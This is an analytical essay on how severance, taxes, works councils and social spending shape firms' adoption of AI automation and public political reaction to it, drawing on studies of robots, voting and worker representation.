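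Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that severance only narrows the problem and only a tax solves it. In their seven-firm example, the right tax on a €45,000 job is €13,500. By the same equations, a compulsory payment of about €14,500 to each laid-off worker would also reduce automation to 35%. They would still consider 35% too much automation, because firms acting together would also want to avoid the payments and would automate even less. The model covers a single period, so if the savings last for years, a one-off payment would have to be larger.

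Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also mention codetermination as a way of giving workers a share of profits, and profit-sharing reduces over-automation in their model. German board seats give workers votes but no share of profits, and Jäger and colleagues found no sign that these votes raise workers' share of what the firm produces. Collective agreements might do more than the model suggests. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reason that firms would break any voluntary deal to limit automation, but a union can enforce an industry agreement in court. Such an agreement would still leave out start-ups, foreign rivals and any other firm that hadn't signed it.

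In Levy Yeyati's model, a firm would automate too fast even if it paid for everything its dismissed clerk lost, because the dismissal also costs other people waiting to retrain. At the peak of the slower transition, displacing one more worker costs her 1.2 years of average earnings and costs others in the retraining queue a combined 1.3 years. Five years later, the cost to others falls to about half a year. The ideal charge on firms would therefore be highest when most firms are automating, whereas severance usually depends on the worker's pay and length of service. Doubling retraining capacity would cut the cost to others from 1.3 years to 0.3.

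Keeping workers in the firm might help more here than making dismissal expensive, because a clerk whose colleagues train her for a new job doesn't join the queue for retraining. The model doesn't cover this case, and the benefit would shrink if firms sent everyone to the same outside courses.

A delay helps with the queue only if it spreads displacement out or gives training providers time to expand. If every French employer waits three months for its works council's opinion, displacement peaks three months later at the same level. Dismissal costs could even make displacement more sudden. Sadun argues that when reorganising has a large fixed cost, firms wait longer and then change more abruptly. A firm that puts off automating until the savings cover its legal and severance costs may then convert a whole department at once. German rules on mass dismissals instead encourage gradual change,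 since a firm can avoid them by spreading the dismissals over several months.

### How displacement costs change what a firm buys

Suppose the insurer can buy one of two systems, each lasting four years. The first system drafts letters and replaces ten clerks. It costs €1.4 million and saves €1.8 million in pay over the four years, a gain of €400,000. This is so-so automation, because the software costs nearly as much as the people it replaces.

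The second system looks for fraud. It costs €460,000, saves €360,000 in pay by replacing two clerks, and helps the remaining clerks stop €400,000 of false claims, for a gain of €300,000. The insurer's choice depends on the cost of severance or retraining for each displaced clerk.

| Cost of displacing one clerk | Gain from the letter system | Gain from the fraud system | Insurer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
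| 0 | 400 | 300 | Letter system |
| 10 | 300 | 280 | Letter system |
| 30 | 100 | 240 | Fraud system |
| 45 | −50 | 210 | Fraud system |

*An illustrative calculation, in thousand euros.*

The insurer switches from the letter system to the fraud system once displacing a clerk costs more than €12,500. Above €40,000, it would reject the letter system even if no other system were available. The fraud system remains profitable at much higher displacement costs because it earns €150,000 for each clerk it displaces.

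Whether the switch is good depends on what happens to the clerks. If they would all quickly find equally good jobs, the letter system creates €100,000 more value, and dismissal costs lead the insurer to the worse choice. If each displaced clerk would lose €30,000 in earnings, the fraud system leaves the firm and its workers €140,000 better off in total. Dismissal costs therefore improve the firm's decisions when they are close to what workers lose.

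There are two other problems. A firm with high staff turnover can wait for people to leave and buy the letter system anyway. Firms also often can't tell so-so automation from a promising system in its first year. Sadun notes that firms have to experiment because they don't know in advance which tasks generative AI will be useful for. High displacement costs discourage some of those experiments, though a trial that displaces nobody should not incur them.

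No study has tested this selection effect for AI. For robots, the main support is that German plants with works councils had more fenced robots, which is at best indirect evidence of quality.

### Worker representation and the design of jobs

Institutions may also affect how easy jobs are to automate. An employer who wants workers to be easy to monitor and replace has a reason to divide their work into simple, repetitive tasks, which are also easier to automate. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2021) argues that elected representatives weaken this motive because they can offer commitment from the workforce in return for more varied work. Workers with interesting jobs also have more reason to organise. A workplace can therefore remain in either of two self-sustaining patterns, varied jobs with representation or simple jobs without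 it.

They tested this with surveys from 2010 and 2015, each covering about 44,000 workers across Europe. They scored each job's automation risk from the tasks workers reported, such as solving unforeseen problems or dealing with customers. Where there was a union, works council or similar body, the risk was 2.2% lower than in otherwise similar jobs without one. The chance of being in a high-risk job was 3.5 percentage points lower, about half the difference associated with using a computer at work. The link was strongest for less educated workers.

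Belloc and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and their theory implies that causation runs both ways. The low-risk jobs may also be the ones left after a firm has automated the rest, although the estimates are adjusted for computer use and for trends in each industry and country. A second method, which uses how common representation was in the worker's industry and country five years earlier, gives a much larger difference of 13 points. This method assumes that the earlier level of representation affects a worker's automation risk only through whether that worker has representation now, which is hard to believe.

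For AI, the bigger difficulty is that the risk score builds on expert judgments from the early 2010s about what machines couldn't do, including creative work and work that needs social skills. Moving a clerk from copying figures to solving customers' problems would have lowered her score, but generative AI can now do much of the second job too. The variety that representatives seem to protect may still make work better and retraining easier without making the job any safer from AI.

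### What firms use and what developers build

A works council can help choose among the products on the market, but it can't make a developer build a different one. This limit matters if developers underinvest in AI that extends what workers can do, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*. They blame misaligned incentives, an ideology that favours automation, and path dependence, where earlier investment in one kind of technology makes more of the same easier.

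Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish technologies that make labour more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, level expertise or create new tasks. In their view, only new tasks are unambiguously good for workers, because they create demand for expertise that didn't exist before. Software that levels expertise helps some workers and hurts others. If it lets a new clerk settle claims that used to require ten years' experience, it makes the new clerk more valuable and experienced clerks less so.

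The economist Joshua Gans objects in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the idea is too vague to use. He shares the wish for technology with more equal results but writes that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is, and that the paper doesn't settle it. The claims example partly supports him, since one product helps some workers and hurts others. A works council has a narrower question to answer, how a given system would affect the people it represents, and it can often answer that better than a government could. But it will tend to favour the experienced clerk over the newcomer, who may not work there yet.

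Acemoglu and colleagues aim most of their proposed remedies at governments. These include public investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement, and intellectual property rights over workers' expertise. A summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP also lists worker voice in how firms design and deploy AI. A public buyer can pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, and a tax change affects every customer in a country. Property rights would give experienced workers something to bargain with before a developer trains a model on their work.

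Labour institutions can affect developers indirectly, through what their customers buy. If enough firms faced high displacement costs, fewer would want the letter system and more would want the fraud system. But the developer could respond by making the letter system cheaper. At a displacement cost of €45,000, the insurer turns the letter system down because it saves only €40,000 per clerk. If the developer cut the price by €100,000, the system would save €50,000 per clerk, and the insurer would buy it unless it had a better option. High displacement costs can therefore encourage better automation as well as AI that works alongside people.

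One country's rules would also influence a global developer only slightly, unless that country's firms were a large part of the developer's market. Worker seats on the developer's board wouldn't solve this, because the developer's employees would elect those members, who would have no mandate from the claims clerks who work for its customers.

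## Does protecting workers sustain political support for automation?

Protecting workers may sustain political support for automation, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have good evidence that robots change how people vote, and weaker evidence that social spending and works councils make voters more moderate. Hardly any of them studied whether people accepted automation itself.

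| Link in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Robots increase votes for the radical right | Direct for Europe, and fairly direct for Donald Trump in 2016 |
| AI has the same effect | The one study so far points the other way |
| Social spending weakens the reaction | Mixed, and mostly not about automation |
| A say at work makes political attitudes more moderate | Fairly good for Germany, but not about automation |
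| Protected workers accept more automation | No direct test |
| Unprotected outsiders become angrier | No direct test |

Automation is politically sustainable if workers and the public keep accepting it and don't strike against it or elect a government that will restrict it. Votes for a particular party are a poor measure of this. A claims clerk may vote for a nationalist party because of immigration and still like the software that drafts her letters, while a colleague who wants the software banned may vote for a centrist party.

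Machines can also spread without workers' acceptance. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) report in *Political machinery* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%. Workers rioted and smashed machines, but the government sided with the factory owners, and most of the rioters could not vote. A democratic government would find it much harder to side with owners against workers for 60 years.

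### What people say about automation

The politicians who gained most from economic discontent have rarely blamed machines. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) report that by April 2020, Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets and trade or tariffs in at least 528. Americans without work blamed technology and offshoring about equally. In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they weren't working, and 32% said the same of jobs going overseas.

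In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans said there should be a limit on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, and 85% favoured restricting machines to hazardous jobs. A majority therefore supported slowing automation well before generative AI, but nobody had organised that majority.

More recent figures measure worry about AI rather than opposition to it. Stan reported in August 2026 that 53% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll feared AI would put someone in their household out of work. In a separate survey by the company Software Finder, 53% of workers worried that AI would make their role feel less necessary. Neither figure shows whether people with a union or a secure contract worry less.

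### How robots changed votes

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) provides the best European evidence. It covers 14 countries between 1993 and 2016 and uses two methods. The first compares election results across districts, measuring each district's exposure to robots much as Dauth and colleagues did for German regions.

The second method estimated each person's exposure from their age, sex and education, and from the jobs that similar people in the same region had held before the robots came. Both methods showed that exposure raised support for nationalist and radical-right parties.

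Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points in radical-right voting between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure to automation. This effect is large relative to average support, which was about 5%.

The individual measure includes people who never got the factory job they would once have got, which is an unusual strength. But it also counts a man who left school early in a car-making region as highly exposed whatever his job, and he may favour the radical right for other reasons. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that the result held after adjusting for globalisation, nativism, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status. If automation makes people more hostile to immigrants, these adjustments hide part of its effect.

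Left-wing parties gained no votes from exposure to robots, and mainstream left-wing parties may have lost some. This is odd, because workers at risk of automation say they want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer believe governments can afford to compensate them, and that unions have become too weak to keep manual workers voting for the left.

People also seem to shift the blame for automation onto trade and immigrants. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik in which people favoured trade protection even when technology had caused the job losses. In another, people asked to plan layoffs chose to dismiss more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Neither experiment tested whether a promise of retraining or compensation makes people more willing to accept automation.

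Frey and colleagues compared the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections in 3,108 counties. They calculated exposure in a similar way, from robot growth in each area's industries between 2011 and 2015. Their preferred estimate uses the industry mix of 1980 so that recent local events can't distort it. In that estimate, Trump gained about 0.9 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The average county swung to the Republicans by 5.9 points, so robots explain a small part of the swing.

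They also calculated who would have won if robot exposure had hardly grown. Hillary Clinton needed all three of the states below.

| State | Trump's actual lead | Lead with hardly any new robots, preferred estimate | Same, simpler estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.4 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | +0.3 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | +0.4 |

*Percent of votes, with 95% less growth in exposure. The last column rescales the preferred results to the study's ordinary regression with the same controls. Source: Frey and colleagues.*

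In the preferred estimate, Trump loses Pennsylvania by roughly 600 votes out of six million, so a slightly smaller effect would have left him president. In the simpler estimate, he loses only Michigan and still wins. Whether robots decided the election therefore depends on the exact estimate. The evidence that they helped Trump is much stronger, although places that made cars in 1980 differ from the rest of the country in other ways besides their use of robots.

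AI may have different political effects. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that AI adoption raised the Democratic share of the vote in 2020 and 2024, partly because local economic conditions improved. But they measured adoption by how tight the local market for AI labour was, which probably identifies places competing for AI specialists rather than places where software had taken over clerks' work. The last election they cover also came before most of the recent growth in what AI can do.

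### Fear of decline or actual loss?

Which protection would help depends on what people are reacting to. Thomas Kurer followed routine workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland and concluded that they turned to the populist right to defend a status they feared losing, not because they had become poor. *The declining middle*, by IFOW, a British research institute on work, summarises his study. A second IFOW summary adds that people in actual hardship tend to become apathetic about politics.

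If so, severance pay and unemployment benefits mostly reach people who no longer drive the political reaction. Keeping the clerk employed may not be enough either, because if the insurer moves her to a lower pay group, she still suffers the loss of status that Kurer's workers feared. Routine workers in German plants with works councils seem to have had their pay protected, and this might then matter more politically than the extra retention, though nobody has connected that protection to the political reaction.

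Strong labour institutions don't remove workers' fear of automation. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* found that in Norway, where unions are strong and many firms have worker directors, robots in the local labour market made workers more afraid that a machine would replace them.

### Does social spending weaken the reaction?

Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism* provides the most favourable evidence. It examines 189 national elections in Western Europe between 1990 and 2017, and voter surveys. Populist parties did worse where governments spent more on income support for the unemployed. With unemployment held constant, 25% more labour market spending was associated with a fall from 13% to 7% in the chance that an average voter supported a populist party.

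Spending a quarter more probably would not by itself almost halve the populist vote. Countries with generous benefits differ from others in many other ways, and a country in a debt crisis may cut benefits and lose its citizens' trust at the same time. Foster and Frieden say their data don't allow strong causal claims.

They also review narrower studies. Rickard found that compensation for jobs lost to globalisation modestly reduced right-wing populism in France. Halikiopoulou and Vlandas found that unemployment benefits and labour market protections weakened the link between unemployment and far-right support. That is the closest any of this work comes to studying dismissal law.

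Of these studies, only Gingrich (2019) examined compensation for workers facing automation, and she found the least evidence that it works. Foster and Frieden report that the effects were "weak or inconsistent", and that compensation may even have strengthened the far right. This doesn't prove that compensation is useless, because if governments spend most where automation has done the most damage, spending will look harmful even if it helps. Still, the study closest to the question gives little support to the idea that governments can reduce the backlash against automation through social spending.

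The evidence that cuts cause anger is stronger. Foster and Frieden cite research linking austerity to support for Brexit, and income losses from welfare cuts to support for the Sweden Democrats. Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that spending cuts push economically vulnerable voters towards populists and barely affect people who are doing well. Withdrawing protection may therefore do more political harm than introducing it does good. An employer or government that expects AI to make a job guarantee unaffordable in five years has some reason to promise less now.

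Retraining may also be a poor way to win support for automation. Since the 1990s, European governments have moved money from unemployment benefits to training, childcare and education. Surveys that Foster and Frieden review suggest that populist voters are the group most in favour of cash benefits and least in favour of this newer spending, which often does little for a 55-year-old who has lost a factory job. Training within the firm that leads to a job might be more popular than a public programme, but the surveys don't distinguish between the two.

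### Does a say at work change political attitudes?

Works councils could affect politics even if they saved no jobs, by giving workers practice in influencing decisions. *Works Councils and Workers' Party Preferences in Germany* (Jirjahn and Le, 2023) tests this on native-born men in private firms, using a large household survey that interviewed people repeatedly between 2006 and 2019. Part of the analysis followed the same men as they moved between workplaces with and without a council, so its results can't be explained by moderate men choosing firms with councils.

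| Party preference among men | Share in the sample (%) | Difference with a works council (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 11.1 | +1.9 |
| The Left | 3.0 | +0.9 |
| Extreme right | 0.8 | −0.4 |

*Men with at least a moderate preference for the party. Source: Jirjahn and Le.*

The fall of half in the last row amounts to only four men in a thousand, and "extreme right" covers only three tiny parties. The Alternative for Germany (AfD), by far the largest party on the radical right, isn't among them, because the survey offered it as an answer only from 2016 and Jirjahn and Le grouped it with other parties. So the study can't show whether works councils reduce support for the party that most resembles those in the robot research. A man who moves to a firm with a council also tends to get a better job in other respects, although the study adjusts for pay, firm size and much else.

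*Can worker codetermination stabilize democracies?* (Pfeifer, 2023) found that German workers with a council were more satisfied with democracy, again including in comparisons of the same people over time. *Political Spillovers of Worker Representation* (Jirjahn, 2025) reviews studies from many countries in which union members vote more often and are less likely to choose the radical right. Jirjahn thinks experience of democracy at work explains much of this, but accepts that some worker organisations aren't run democratically and that researchers have often assumed this explanation without testing it. The effect of councils on party preference appears only among men.

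*How Work Shapes Democracy* (Hövermann, Kohlrausch and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 workers in ten EU countries for a foundation close to the German unions. Workers with more say in their jobs held fewer anti-democratic attitudes, and worries about changes in the labour market were also linked to these attitudes. The attitudes had no simple link to far-right voting, which depended on the parties on offer and the political climate in each country. Workers were interviewed only once, so contented people may also have described their workplaces more favourably.

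None of these studies asked workers about automation. A works council could make a clerk more satisfied with democracy and also better able to oppose claims-processing software.

### Consent or obstruction?

One view is that worker representation builds consent, because workers who share the gains and have a say in the plans have less reason to resist. The other is that it gives opponents a way to block a technology and makes everyone outside the firm angrier.

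The German evidence on obstruction mostly favours the first account. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel report that in 2018, over 90% of managements either agreed with their works council from the start or negotiated a joint solution. They also found, as Stettes later did, that companies with councils were not significantly less digital. Employers funded these researchers, so they had no obvious reason to flatter works councils. But an agreement between management and council doesn't show that the workforce is content, and management may have reached some of these agreements by dropping the parts the council disliked.

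Conflict is still common. Among companies that rely on new processes, 56% told Stettes of disputes over the resulting reorganisation, some between groups of employees. Such disputes may even help sustain political support for automation, if people would otherwise vote on the same grievances. Hyundai's union, for instance, first demanded a veto over robots but later accepted that the company needs them.

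Consent may also be hard to sustain because automation shrinks the unions that could provide it. Anelli and other co-authors studied 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018, and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. It fell because jobs moved to industries where fewer people belong to a union, and there was no clear decline within the automating industries. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his co-authors suspect the decline of unions partly explains why the reaction to automation took a right-wing form.

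The claim about outsiders is plausible but untested. Suppose the insurer keeps all 50 clerks, and consultation wins over 15 who would otherwise have opposed the software. If the insurer also stops hiring, and 15 young people who would have got jobs there turn against AI, keeping the clerks has produced no net gain in political support. A works council can't help those young people. They resemble the people in the European robot study who never got factory jobs.

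But a rejected applicant doesn't know that she was turned down because of software or an existing employee's job guarantee, so she may not blame either. In the European study, people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Outsiders could react to AI in the same way. Deployment might then meet little direct opposition while the politics around it became more hostile.
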